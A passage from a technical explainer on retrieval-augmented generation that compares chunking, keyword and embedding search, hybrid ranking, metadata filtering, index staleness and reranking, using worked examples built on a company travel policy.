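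Chong tested a version of this idea that uses headings as the child chunks. The system compared the question with every heading, took up to three matches and added up to five full pages from those sections to the chunks it had already found. On 24 questions with two language models, adding these pages produced a small but statistically significant improvement in the answers, and explained about 1 per cent of the variation in their scores. A narrower method, which only added neighbouring chunks under the same heading, made no measurable difference. The test may slightly favour the page-loading method because the reference answers came from the same system with all its features switched on, although Chong's procedure included manually checking them against the documents.

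### Writing a line of context for each chunk

Parents supply missing context after the search has found a child, but the search still has to find a child that may not mention hotels. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, published in 2024, describes a repair that acts before the search. For every chunk, a language model receives the whole document and the chunk, and writes a short explanation of where the chunk belongs. The system puts this text, usually 50 to 100 tokens, at the top of the chunk and then indexes the two together, both as an embedding and by its words. Chunk 18 might become:

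```
From the company's travel policy, section "Hotel limits per night".
"This limit" refers to the nightly hotel limits for Oslo and Bergen.

This limit rises by 10 per cent during trade fairs.
Booking. Employees book hotels through the travel desk.
```

A search for hotel limits can now match this chunk by both meaning and wording. If the system also passes the added lines to the model that writes the answer, the model's input will show which limit the sentence refers to.

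Anthropic measured the share of relevant material missing from the top 20 chunks, averaged over collections of program code, fiction and scientific papers. With ordinary embeddings, the figure was 5.7 per cent. Adding context to each chunk before embedding it reduced this to 3.7 per cent, and also using a keyword index of the same lengthened chunks reduced it to 2.9 per cent. Keyword search itself may account for some of the second improvement. Assuming documents of 8,000 tokens and a discount for sending the same document repeatedly, Anthropic put the one-time cost of adding context at $1.02 per million tokens of documents, or a few cents at most for one travel policy.

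Later tests were less favourable to generated context. *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on web pages and Wikipedia articles, using three embedding models. Generated context rarely gave a statistically significant advantage over plain windows of 512 tokens. With one embedding model, for example, the search placed the right document among the top 100 results for 94.0 per cent of Wikipedia questions with plain windows, 93.9 per cent with generated context, and 94.3 per cent when every chunk began with the article's title. Adding the title costs nothing, while generating context for 10,000 articles would cost an estimated $10 to $15.

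The two results conflict less than they seem to. Caspari and colleagues counted a search as successful if it found any chunk of the right document. Wikipedia articles are about clearly named subjects, so a chunk often shows which article it comes from even without added context. Their test didn't measure whether the context helped find the right passage within a document, which is what the employee needs once the search has reached the travel policy. However, the favourable figures come from a company that sells the models that write the context.

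### Embedding the document before splitting it

Late chunking supplies context without generating any text. The usual procedure splits the document and then embeds each chunk in isolation. Günther, Mohr and colleagues (2024), in *Late Chunking*, reverse the order. The embedding model first reads the whole document, or as much of it as fits, and produces a vector for each token. Because the model has read the surrounding text, the vector for "limit" in "This limit" can reflect the hotel table above it. Only then does the program apply the chunk boundaries and average the vectors within each chunk:

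```
embedding of a chunk  =  (v_start + … + v_end) / number of tokens in the chunk
```

Here v_start and v_end are the vectors of the chunk's first and last tokens. Ordinary embedding with averaging uses the same formula, but in this method the vectors also depend on text outside the chunk.

Günther and colleagues illustrate the effect with a sentence from the Wikipedia article on Berlin that begins "Its more than 3.85 million inhabitants" and never names the city. They compared the sentence's embedding with that of the word "Berlin" by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the directions of two embeddings match and has a maximum of 1. The similarity was 0.71 when the model embedded the sentence alone and 0.82 with late chunking. On four standard test collections, late chunking raised the average ranking score by 2.7 to 3.6 per cent, depending on the splitting method. One of the models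 they used can process up to 8,192 tokens at once, or roughly ten pages, so it would have to process the forty-page policy in several overlapping parts.

Late chunking helps a search find the right document, but it can make the right passage harder to find. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the gains on collections of documents, although the gains were close to zero for paragraph chunks, presumably because many of the short test documents consist of a single paragraph. They then asked 3,000 questions about details in 100 novels and let the system search only the right book. Late chunking reduced the average ranking score with all four embedding models, by 4 and 5 per cent with two of them and by 30 and 53 per cent with the others. This is probably because every chunk takes on some of the meaning of the whole book, which makes the chunks harder to tell apart. Similarly, late chunking might help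 the search find the travel policy among the company's files but make the hotel section harder to distinguish from the section on trains.

It also changes only the embedding, so keyword search gains nothing from it. If chunk 18 reaches the prompt alone, its text still refers to "this limit" without giving an amount. A written line of context can help with both problems, though it can also be wrong.

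### The comparison of 36 splitting methods

In *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (March 2026), Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn tested 36 ways of splitting text from six fields, including law, health and physics, with five embedding models. They concluded that splitting by content works much better than cutting at a fixed length.

Their main measure was nDCG@5, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top five results. It rewards a search for finding relevant chunks and for ranking them high. A language model first grades each chunk as 0 (irrelevant), 1 (partly relevant) or 2 (fully relevant). The calculation then divides each grade by a number that grows with the rank, adds up the results and compares the total with the best one possible:

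```
DCG@5   =  g1/log2(2) + g2/log2(3) + g3/log2(4) + g4/log2(5) + g5/log2(6)

nDCG@5  =  DCG@5 / DCG@5 of the ideal ranking
```

The grade of the first result, g1, counts in full, while the second result's grade is multiplied by 0.63, the fourth's by 0.43 and the fifth's by 0.39. Suppose a search returns chunks with the grades 0, 2, 0, 1, 0. Its DCG@5 is 2 × 0.63 + 1 × 0.43, or 1.69. For the ideal ranking, Shaukat and colleagues used the five best grades that any of the 36 methods had achieved on the question. If those were 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, the ideal DCG@5 is 4.19, and the search's score is 1.69 / 4.19, or 0.40.

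Groups of two paragraphs that overlap by one had the highest average score, 0.459. Chunks of variable length between 50 and 200 tokens were second with 0.441, and were the best choice in biology, physics and health. Fixed windows measured in characters scored 0.244. The first result was fully relevant for 24 per cent of questions with paragraph groups, but for only 2 to 3 per cent with fixed character windows.

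However, these character windows were only 100 characters long, and the sentence about trade fairs alone has 51. The basic fixed windows measured in tokens were also short, at 50 tokens each, or about a tenth of the usual length. Because the comparison changes both chunk size and splitting method, it can't show which made the difference. The grading made size matter even more, because a chunk earned a 2 only if it completely supported the reference answer, and the questions often needed information from several places. Hardly any 100-character chunk could do that, wherever the splitter made its cuts.

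Some of the study's results suggest that chunk size explains much of the gap. The variable chunks of 50 to 200 tokens came close to first place. Another method near the top used 128-token spans, with a new span starting every 64 tokens. Shaukat and colleagues classify it as late chunking, which they define as splitting the document when a question arrives, but the term usually means embedding the document before splitting it. Judging by its settings, the method resembles a fixed window with overlap, but is longer than the fixed windows that did badly. Its good result therefore provides little evidence about late chunking in the usual sense, and it counts against the conclusion that fixed windows perform poorly.

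### Fixed windows of the usual length

Fixed windows do much better when they are longer. Śmigielski, Rajkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave them 512 tokens and an overlap of 50, and compared them with seven other methods on novels, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles. Only one alternative beat them on average across the complete set of tests, a recursive form of semantic splitting:

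| | Fixed windows | Recursive semantic splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the top 5 results | 87.7% | 89.4% |
| Recall@10 | 44.8% | 53.8% |
| Quality of the answers (1 to 5) | 3.76 | 3.86 |
| Average time to split a collection | under 1 second | 4.9 minutes |

The nine-point gap in recall probably overstates the difference between the methods. When a test collection didn't mark the exact answer, Śmigielski and colleagues counted every chunk of the right document as relevant, so a method that made more chunks had to find more of them to reach the same recall. On one set of novels, no method reached 1 per cent recall. The quality of the answers differed little. Semantic splitting led on novels and trivia questions, while fixed windows were level or slightly ahead on the encyclopedia articles.

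The methods that rely on a language model often failed to finish. LumberChunker exceeded the 48-hour limit on seven of the eleven collections. It had the highest average answer score, 4.35, but that covers only three of the four collections it completed, because the fourth wasn't part of the answer test. Fixed windows scored 4.33 on the same three.

In other studies with windows of normal length, the choice between simple methods also mattered little. Zhou and colleagues found that windows of 256 tokens, groups of five sentences and whole paragraphs usually scored within a few per cent of each other on collections of documents. In *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* (2026), fixed windows retrieved 96.7 per cent of the evidence in English articles and recursive splitting 96.8 per cent.

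Search within a single long text is the main exception. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on the novels, LumberChunker scored 18 to 23 per cent higher than paragraph chunks. Chunk size may again explain part of the difference, since any chunk that overlapped with the right paragraph counted as correct, which favours longer chunks. But for a small set of long narrative texts that rarely change, having a language model choose the cuts may be worth the time.

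### When extraction, splitting and search interact

Most of these studies start from text that someone has already extracted. Singh tested the steps together in *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (September 2026), using four Indian government documents: rules on leave, rules on conduct, a large compilation of service rules and the Right to Information Act. These documents are more like a travel policy than novels are.

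The test used three parsers, programs that extract text from a file. One took the plain text of each page, another also labelled each paragraph with the nearest heading, and the third, Docling, analysed the page layout. The test also used three splitters, all with a target of 256 tokens per chunk. The first made fixed windows, the second avoided breaking sentences, and the third kept to sections and put the document and section names at the top of each chunk. Singh ran every combination of parser and splitter with five embedding models and with BM25, on 800 questions that a language model had written along with the exact evidence for each.

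The index contained between 98.3 and 99.8 per cent of the evidence, whichever parser and splitter had produced it. The best combination used plain text, section-aware chunks and an embedding model called BGE-small. Its index contained 99.8 per cent of the evidence, and 95.8 per cent appeared in the top ten results. Extraction and splitting had therefore lost about 0.2 percentage points, while the search lost about 4 more by ranking the right chunks too low.

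Extraction and splitting may still have caused failures that Singh's method didn't count. Singh discarded any question whose evidence didn't match the source text, which would have removed questions about passages garbled during extraction. Singh also counted evidence as present if a chunk contained 80 per cent of its tokens, in any order. By this rule, "This limit rises by 10 per cent during trade fairs" is present in chunk 18, although a reader can't tell from that chunk what the limit is. Splitting may also have caused some of the ranking losses, because a chunk that has lost its context is harder to rank correctly.

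The best parser depended on the splitter. In Singh's statistical model, the baseline is heading-labelled text split into fixed windows. Switching to plain text alone raised Recall@10 by 3.9 points, and switching to sentence-aware chunks alone raised it by 2.8. Making both changes lowered it by 1.0 point, although the separate gains add up to 6.7. Labelling paragraphs with their headings also brought no benefit when the splitter did the same. Singh suspects that the second label mostly used up space in the chunk.

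Keyword search (BM25) did better on the leave and conduct rules, while embeddings did better on the compilation and the Act. Averaged over all four documents, three of the five embedding models beat BM25 by 2.4 to 3.6 points, one was about level, and MPNet was 3.4 points behind. On one type of question about tables, MPNet found 43 per cent of the evidence in the top five results, while the other methods found 79 to 97 per cent. BM25 took under 2 milliseconds per search, compared with about 11 for the best embedding models. Few of the differences in individual combinations were statistically significant, but the results give no reason to expect one kind of search to do better on every document.

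### Choosing a method for the travel policy

The evidence supports starting with chunks of about 256 to 512 tokens that end at paragraph breaks and begin with the document's title and section heading. In Singh's tests with one parser and one embedding model, 256 tokens worked slightly better than 384 or 512. Paragraph breaks may not improve the search much, but they reduce how much text the system has to embed again after an edit. If the company adds a sentence on page 2, the text in every later fixed window shifts, and the system has to embed all of those windows again. With paragraph breaks, most later chunks stay the same. *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* replayed real edits to English articles and found that the system had to embed an average of 57 per cent of the text again with fixed windows and 38 per cent with chunks based on paragraphs.

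Studies disagree on whether overlap between chunks helps. Singh found that an overlap of 32 tokens beat overlaps of 0 and 64 tokens at every chunk size, raising recall in the top five from about 87 to 90 per cent with chunks of 256 tokens. In *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions*, overlaps of 32 and 64 tokens lowered recall by 3.0 and 3.9 points in English, though the 3.0-point loss could be due to chance, and made little difference in Chinese. Singh measured recall in the top five chunks regardless of how much text they repeated, while the other study limited the total amount of retrieved text, so repeated passages took space from new ones. Overlap is therefore more likely to help when the prompt has room for the repeated text.

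The value of generated context and late chunking is also unsettled, so the company would have to try both on its own questions. Generated context is more promising for a policy full of phrases such as "this limit" and "the above amount", because the added words can help the search find the chunk and help the model interpret it. But if the hotel section fits into one chunk, keeping it whole solves the same problem without adding any text. Since parsers and splitters affect each other, the company should test them together and include a few questions that need both the table and the sentence below it, like the one about the trade fair.

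## Matching a question to chunks by words and by meaning

The search has to find the hotel table in the index even if the employee's question doesn't use the policy's words. Keyword search and dense retrieval each miss chunks that the other finds, so many systems use both.

### Comparing words

BM25, short for "best matching 25", scores a chunk by the question words it contains and ignores their order. It grew out of work by Stephen Robertson, Karen Spärck Jones and others in the 1970s and 1980s. A common version is:

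```
score(D, Q)  =  Σ_w  IDF(w) · f(w, D) · (k1 + 1) / ( f(w, D) + k1 · (1 − b + b · |D| / avgdl) )

IDF(w)       =  ln( 1 + (N − n(w) + 0.5) / (n(w) + 0.5) )
```

Q is the question, D is a chunk, and Σ_w adds up the contributions of the question's words. The word w occurs f(w, D) times in the chunk, |D| is the chunk's length in words, and avgdl is the average length of all chunks. IDF, the inverse document frequency, measures how rare a word is. N is the number of chunks in the index, and n(w) is the number that contain w. The designer sets k1, usually between 1.2 and 2.0, and b, usually 0.75.

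Suppose the company's index holds 1,000 chunks with an average length of 100 words, and k1 is 1.2. To keep the sum short, this example counts only "hotel", "Oslo" and "2026" from the employee's question. The chunk with the hotel table contains each term once. A chunk about booking contains "hotel" three times and neither of the other terms. Both chunks are 100 words long.

| Word | Chunks that contain it | IDF | Hotel table | Booking |
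|---|---|---|---|---|
| hotel | 50 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 4.69 |
| Oslo | 10 | 4.56 | 4.56 | 0 |
| 2026 | 150 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 0 |
| Total | | | 9.44 | 4.69 |

The hotel table scores highest mainly because it contains "Oslo", the rarest of the three words. Repetition raises the booking chunk's score only a little. Three mentions of "hotel" add 1.57 times as much as one, and no number of mentions could add more than 2.2 times as much. The same matches score lower in a longer chunk, because a long chunk is more likely to contain a word by chance. If the hotel table were in a 200-word chunk, its score would fall to 6.70.

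BM25 fails when the question and the chunk use different words. If the employee asks about the "accommodation ceiling in Norway's capital", the hotel table scores close to zero. Even "hotels" doesn't match "hotel" unless the software reduces both to the same stem.

In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) measured this weakness with 46 short profiles of invented people and questions such as "Who likes apples?" When they replaced the items in the profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89 per cent. The score of Qwen3, an embedding model, fell by 38.9 per cent. After the replacement, most of the embedding models they tested did better than BM25.

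### Comparing embeddings

Dense retrieval usually ranks chunks by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the question's:

```
cos(q, d)  =  (q1·d1 + q2·d2 + … + qm·dm) / ( |q| · |d| )
```

Here q and d are the embeddings of the question and the chunk, m is how many numbers each contains, and |q| and |d| are their lengths (the square root of the sum of the squared numbers). Real embeddings usually have between several hundred and 4,096 numbers, but this example uses two. The question is (3, 4), the hotel table is (4, 3) and a chunk about receipts is (4, −3). All three have length 5. The hotel table's similarity to the question is (12 + 12) / 25, or 0.96, and the receipts chunk's is (12 − 12) / 25, or 0.

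The model embeds the question and the chunk separately, so a search only has to compare lists of numbers, which is fast. But the model embeds the hotel table before anyone asks about it, so the same list of numbers has to match questions about Oslo, Bergen, last year's limits and trade fairs.

An embedding model learns what should count as similar from examples. Typically, each example contains a question, a passage that answers it and some passages that don't. Training then reduces this quantity, or a close relative of it:

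```
loss  =  − ln( exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ) )
```

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the question and the right passage, and Σ_j sums over all the passages in the comparison, including the right one. The setting τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity count. The loss is close to zero when the right passage scores far above the others.

How much the model learns from an example depends on the wrong passages included. Suppose τ is 0.1, the right passage scores 0.8 and an unrelated passage scores 0.1. The loss is then 0.0009, so the model learns almost nothing from this example. Adding a wrong passage that scores 0.7, perhaps one about meal allowances in Oslo, raises the loss to 0.31. Developers find such "hard negatives" by taking high-ranked wrong results from BM25 or from an earlier version of the model. According to Cirillo and colleagues, a model trained without them doesn't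 learn fine distinctions of relevance.

A popular model can be a poor choice for search if it was trained for another purpose. LaBSE, which users have downloaded more than 10 million times, was trained to match sentences with their translations, not to match short questions with longer passages that answer them. On four collections from BEIR, a standard set of retrieval tests, Cirillo and colleagues measured an average nDCG@10 of 0.188 for LaBSE and 0.638 for Google's embedding model.

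### Searching a very large index

Comparing the question with every chunk is practical for a few thousand chunks, but for billions it is slow and takes a lot of computing power. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) built an index of 1.9 billion passages. With 768 numbers per passage, the embeddings alone take up more than five terabytes, too much to fit in an ordinary server's memory.

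They used approximate nearest-neighbour search, which saves time and memory. Their program divides the embeddings into clusters and keeps a compressed copy of each embedding in memory. When a question arrives, it searches only the nearest clusters. This version needs 456 gigabytes and answers in under a second. It can miss one of the closest matches if that passage is in a skipped cluster or if compression has changed its score.

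To recover some of the lost accuracy, Lyu and colleagues had the approximate search return a longer list, typically 100 to 1,000 passages, and scored those again with full embeddings stored on disk. Retrieval with the approximate search alone improved a small Llama model's accuracy on MMLU Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, by 26 per cent. Adding the second step raised the improvement to 33 per cent, but that step also used a stronger embedding model, so the extra gain doesn't come only from undoing the compression. A company with a few thousand chunks can avoid the loss of accuracy by comparing the question with all of them.

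### What embeddings blur

When a model compresses a chunk of any length into one vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers, it can't preserve every detail. The general topic tends to survive, but names, codes and numbers can get lost. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) calls this loss of exact wording "lexical collapse".

This causes trouble in a company's files, where many texts differ only in such details. The 2025 and 2026 versions of a travel policy may be identical except for a few digits, so their embeddings will probably be nearly identical. The same is true of texts about expense forms TR-114 and TR-141, or about hotels in Oslo and Bergen. BM25 treats each code or year as a separate word, so it can tell them apart if the extraction software has kept them intact.

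Negation is difficult for both methods. "The company pays for hotel breakfasts" and "The company does not pay for hotel breakfasts" share a topic and nearly all their words. An embedding model may place them close together, and BM25 gives little weight to a word as common as "not". This may not matter for a question about breakfast, since either sentence would answer it, but a search for all the costs that the company does not cover may also return costs that it does.

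Dense retrieval also returns results when the index contains no answer. If the employee asks about hotels in Tromsø, which the policy doesn't list, some chunk still has the highest cosine similarity, and it will probably be the Oslo and Bergen table. BM25 returns an empty list only if no chunk shares a word with the question, and here "hotel" would match. A designer can set a minimum score, but the score reflects similarity of topic more than whether the text contains enough to answer the question. The right minimum also differs between models and collections.

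The problem gets worse as the index grows, because more irrelevant chunks can score well. In *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, S. Agarwal and colleagues (2026) added about a million web passages to SciFact, a small collection of scientific texts, and recall@10 for the original questions fell by roughly 20 per cent.

### The limit on a single vector

Weller and colleagues argue that dense retrieval also has a mathematical limit on which combinations of chunks can appear together at the top of the results, and that better training can't remove this limit.

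If each embedding has two numbers and length 1, every text is a point on a circle. If four chunks are spaced evenly around it in the order hotels, meals, trains, flights, the two nearest to any question are always neighbours. Hotels and meals can be the top two, but hotels and trains cannot, because they lie opposite each other. Training on questions would not change this while the chunks stay where they are. With three numbers per embedding, the texts lie on a sphere, where these four chunks can be placed so that any two of them can be the top two.

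Weller and colleagues then ask how many numbers an embedding needs if every combination of k chunks out of n must be able to come out on top. They also require a gap in the scores, because a right chunk that wins by a tiny margin could lose its place after any small error. If the lowest-scoring right chunk has to score at least 2γ above the best wrong one, the number of dimensions d (the numbers in each embedding) must satisfy:

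```
d  ≥  ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chunks from n. The proof compares two questions that need different combinations, such as hotels and meals for one and hotels and trains for the other. The first question's embedding must score higher with meals than with trains by at least the gap, and the second must do the reverse, so the two embeddings must be at least 2γ apart. The same holds for every other pair of combinations. Balls of radius γ around the embeddings, one for each combination, therefore don't overlap, and the space has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

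With a million chunks and a gap of 0.2, the formula gives a minimum of 12 dimensions for all pairs and 425 for all combinations of 100, but the real requirement is higher. Weller and colleagues also ran an experiment without the language model, adjusting the vectors directly until every pair of documents ranked highest for some question. For 100 documents, they needed about 18 dimensions, whereas the formula gives a minimum of 4. Extending the trend from small cases, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions would be enough for all pairs among about 4 million documents, and 4,096 dimensions for about 250 million.

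They built a test called LIMIT to see whether real models have this problem. It contains 50,000 profiles of invented people, each listing just under 50 things the person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?" Exactly two profiles answer each question. The right answers all come from the same 46 profiles, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair of them.

Embedding models did very badly on these simple questions. According to *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Promptriever placed 19 per cent of the right profiles in its top 100 results, GritLM 16 per cent and Google's Gemini Embeddings about 10 per cent, while BM25 placed nearly 90 per cent there. Even when Weller and colleagues removed all but the 46 relevant profiles, the best embedding model placed less than 60 per cent of the right ones in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model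 that read all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions in one prompt, answered every question correctly.

### Is the number of dimensions really to blame?

Later researchers agree that LIMIT is hard for embeddings but dispute the explanation. S and colleagues cite an older theorem showing that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to rank any k documents first, however large the collection. Each LIMIT query has two relevant documents (k = 2), so five dimensions would be enough, yet the models that failed have hundreds or thousands. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, also find that the required dimension depends on k and not on the size of the collection.

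These results don't contradict the formula above, because they allow the right documents to outscore the others by any margin, however small. The first version of the paper by Weller and colleagues didn't require a minimum margin either. They added one later and now acknowledge that without it the requirement depends only on k.

Wang and colleagues calculate that in a large collection, the gap for all combinations of k documents can't exceed about 1/√k, however many dimensions are used. A gap of 0.2 is therefore possible only up to k = 25. The formula's figure of 425 dimensions for combinations of 100 is misleading, because no number of dimensions would give a gap of 0.2. The designer has to accept a gap of at most about 0.1.

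Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that a moderate number of dimensions is enough to get close to the widest possible gap. That number grows in proportion to k · ln(n/k), where n is the number of documents in the collection and k is the number in the combination. Making the collection a thousand times larger therefore adds only a fixed number of dimensions for each document in the combination. This helps explain how embeddings of about 1,000 numbers can serve collections of billions of documents.

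If the embeddings have enough dimensions for LIMIT, the models must be placing the questions badly. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested whether the document embeddings or the question vectors were at fault. They kept the document embeddings fixed and used the known answers to calculate the best vector they could find for each question. These vectors retrieved more than 95 per cent of the right documents on nearly all of 20 test collections, while the vectors that models produced from the questions rarely reached 50 per cent.

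The 95 per cent shows that a vector that retrieves the right documents usually exists, but it may not be a realistic target. With hundreds of dimensions and only a few right documents, a program given the answers can nearly always find such a vector, whereas a model has to find it from the question alone. After further training on BRIGHT, a collection whose questions often share few words with the right documents, Wikum and colleagues' two models retrieved at least 95 per cent of the right documents for the training questions but only 15 and 25 per cent for new ones.

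The studies disagree on how far training can help with LIMIT. Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar questions about other items, which raised Recall@10 only from near zero to 2.8 per cent, and concluded that unfamiliar text was not the cause of the low scores. S and colleagues trained on part of LIMIT itself and reached about 40 per cent on the rest, up from 1 per cent, but the model's Recall@100 on ordinary web searches fell by more than 40 per cent. In Wikum and colleagues' test, a trained Qwen3 model retrieved only 7 per cent of the right profiles in its top two results for new questions. The studies used different models, training data and measures, so none of them settles how far training can help.

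All these studies found that multi-vector models do better on LIMIT. Such a model keeps a separate vector for every token. For each question token it finds the most similar token in the chunk, then adds up these best matches:

```
score  =  Σ_i  max_j ( q_i · d_j )
```

The vectors q_i and d_j represent the question's i-th token and the chunk's j-th token. Each token has its own vector instead of sharing one with the rest of the chunk, so "Oslo" in the question can match "Oslo" in the table directly. After training, Wikum and colleagues' multi-vector model found 99.8 per cent of the right profiles for new LIMIT questions. Garg and Shiragur (2026) also prove in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for some sets of questions and documents, a single vector would have to be exponentially longer than a set of vectors to rank the documents correctly. But a chunk of 300 tokens needs 300 vectors,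 which makes the index larger and the search slower.

The theoretical limit is unlikely to matter much for a travel policy. If the prompt has room for eight chunks, the two required ones don't have to be the top two, and Weller and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover searches where some wrong results are acceptable. The practical lesson from LIMIT is that a model with good scores on standard tests can still fail on simple questions about items in a list. Keyword search handles such questions well.

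### Merging the two rankings

Hybrid retrieval runs both searches and merges their results. VentureBeat reports that Weller and colleagues recommend this combination to developers. The scores can't simply be added, because BM25 might give a chunk 9.44 while its cosine similarity can't exceed 1. Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) avoids the problem by using only the ranks:

```
RRF score of a chunk  =  Σ  1 / (60 + rank)
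```

The sum covers every ranking in which the chunk appears. Suppose both searches rank the hotel table third, and a chunk about hotel bookings in Oslo comes first in the keyword search and eighth in the dense search.

```
Hotel table:      1/63 + 1/63  =  0.0317
Booking chunk:    1/61 + 1/68  =  0.0311
```

The hotel table wins because both methods rank it fairly high and the constant 60 makes the difference between first and third place small. Without the constant, the booking chunk would win by 1.125 to 0.667.

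RRF can also rank a good result too low when only one search finds it. If an employee types the code of an expense form, BM25 may rank the right chunk first while the dense search leaves it out of its list. The chunk then scores 1/61, or 0.0164. A chunk that both searches rank 60th scores 2/120, or 0.0167, and ranks above it. Designers can reduce this risk by giving one ranking more weight or by always passing on the first few results from each search.

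### Recent comparisons of the two methods

Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues (2026), in *GeopoliticalQA*, compared 15 retrieval systems on 4,980 questions about reports on wars, sanctions and other political risks. The index held 55,353 chunks, and a result counted as correct if the reference answer cited that chunk. BM25 had the highest nDCG@10, ahead of embedding models with up to 8 billion weights:

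| | nDCG@10 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.787 | 87.7% |
| bge-m3 | 0.785 | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.784 | 89.2% |
| OpenAI's large embedding model | 0.717 | 84.5% |

This win was narrow at best, since the difference between BM25 and bge-m3 was not statistically significant and both embedding models in the middle rows found more of the cited chunks in their top ten. Qwen3 would be slightly better for a system that passes all ten chunks to the model.

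The test may also favour BM25. Solopova and colleagues used a hybrid of BM25 and the embedding model E5 to choose the passages for the reference answers. A chunk that neither method ranked high was unlikely to be counted as correct, so they list BM25 and the E5 models for reference but don't name them as winners. A language model also wrote the questions from the reports, and probably reused some of their wording. Still, reports full of names, places and dates suit keyword search, and BM25 clearly beat the commercial embedding services at almost no cost.

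Dense retrieval works better than keyword search when people ask in their own words, as the synonym test showed. It can also work better on formal documents, as most embedding models did in Singh's tests on Indian government rules. A fair test for the travel policy would use questions that employees have asked, since they are more likely than someone with the policy open to write "accommodation" or "how much can I spend".

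### Filters for date, version and access

Neither method can tell whether a chunk is still valid or whether the employee may read it. That information has to come from metadata, which are labels stored with each chunk. For the hotel table they might be:

```
Document: Travel policy          Version: 7
Valid from: 2026-01-01           Valid to: 2026-12-31
Published: 2025-11-15            Readers: all employees
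```

A filter on these labels can exclude all other versions of the policy, which ranking by similarity can't do reliably. But it has to use the right date. A filter for documents published in 2026 would remove this version, because the company published it in November 2025. A rule that always picks the newest version would fail for an employee claiming the cost of a trip taken in 2024. The system should compare the date of the trip with the period when each version is valid, and ask for the date if the question doesn't give one.

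The timing of the filter also matters. If the search returns ten chunks and eight come from expired versions, filtering afterwards leaves only two, even if the index holds many more current chunks on the subject. Filtering before or during the ranking fills all ten places with current chunks. Either way, a wrong label does more damage than a low rank, because a chunk marked as expired by mistake can't appear at all.

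Access rights have to be filtered before any text reaches the prompt. If directors have a separate policy with higher hotel limits, an ordinary employee's search should never return it, because the model might reveal the limits even if told to keep them secret. The filter should also check current permissions. If it relies on an outdated copy in the index, someone who has left the finance department may still be able to search that department's files.

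### When the index is out of date

An index is a copy of the documents, so it becomes stale if it isn't updated when they change. Suppose the company raises the 2026 limit for Oslo from 195 to 205 euros. Until the system processes the new file, the search returns the old table, and the model answers 195 and shows a passage that seems to confirm it. Lewis and colleagues' experiment with two copies of Wikipedia showed that the effect can be large.

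A partial update can be just as harmful. If the system adds the new table without deleting the old one, the index contains two nearly identical chunks with different amounts. Both will rank high for the same question, and the version label may be the only way to tell which is right. Deleted documents cause a similar problem if their chunks stay in the index. To prevent this, the system can give each document a permanent identifier and replace all its chunks together whenever the file changes.

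Changing the embedding model also makes an index stale, even if no document has changed. The same position in the list of numbers generally means different things in different models, so comparing a question embedded by the new model with chunks embedded by the old one gives nearly meaningless scores. The search still returns a full list of results and shows no error message. The company has to embed every chunk again before it switches, and it can test the new index with a few questions whose answers it knows.

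## Reranking results, rewriting the question and searching again

Suppose the search ranks the hotel table twelfth, but the prompt only has room for eight chunks. The model that writes the answer never receives the table. A slower, more accurate model can reorder the results before the list is cut to eight, and a differently worded search might also have ranked the table higher. Some questions need a second search whose wording depends on the results of the first.

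### Reading the question and the chunk together

A reranker processes the question and the chunk together as a single text and scores how well they fit, whereas an embedding model processes them separately. Most rerankers are cross-encoders, in which every word of the question can influence how the model interprets every word of the chunk. Such a model can match "Oslo" in the question to a row of the table and "2026" to a column. Last year's policy and this year's may have nearly identical embeddings, but only one has a 2026 column, and a reranker can give that detail a lot of weight.

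A reranker can't do any of this work in advance, so with an index of 1,000 chunks it would have to run 1,000 times for every question. Systems therefore start with a fast search and pass only the best candidates, often between 20 and 200, to the reranker. This sets a ceiling on what reranking can achieve:

```
Recall@5 after reranking  ≤  Recall@N before reranking
```

N is the number of candidates the reranker receives. If N is 50 and the first search places the right chunk among those 50 for 90 per cent of questions, even a perfect reranker can't raise Recall@5 above 90 per cent.

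Reranking a short list of candidates adds little time. Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, used a reranker with 300 million weights to reorder the top 20 results. The reranker took at most 2 per cent of the total time, and calls to the language model took nearly all the rest. Reranking raised nDCG@10 from 0.450 to 0.490 on questions about finance and from 0.460 to 0.470 on posts from a grammar forum.

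### Changing the text that goes into the search

Other methods change the search text rather than the results. In multi-query retrieval, a language model rewords the question several times, for example as "accommodation allowance Oslo 2026" and "maximum hotel rate in Norway's capital". The system searches with each version and merges the rankings, usually with reciprocal rank fusion. This gives a chunk with unexpected wording more chances to match.

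HyDE (hypothetical document embeddings) searches with an answer invented by a language model. For the employee's question, the model might write, "Employees travelling to Oslo in 2026 may spend up to 240 euros per night on a hotel." The system embeds this sentence and looks for similar chunks. The figure is wrong, but the sentence reads more like a travel policy than the question does, so its embedding may be closer to the right chunk.

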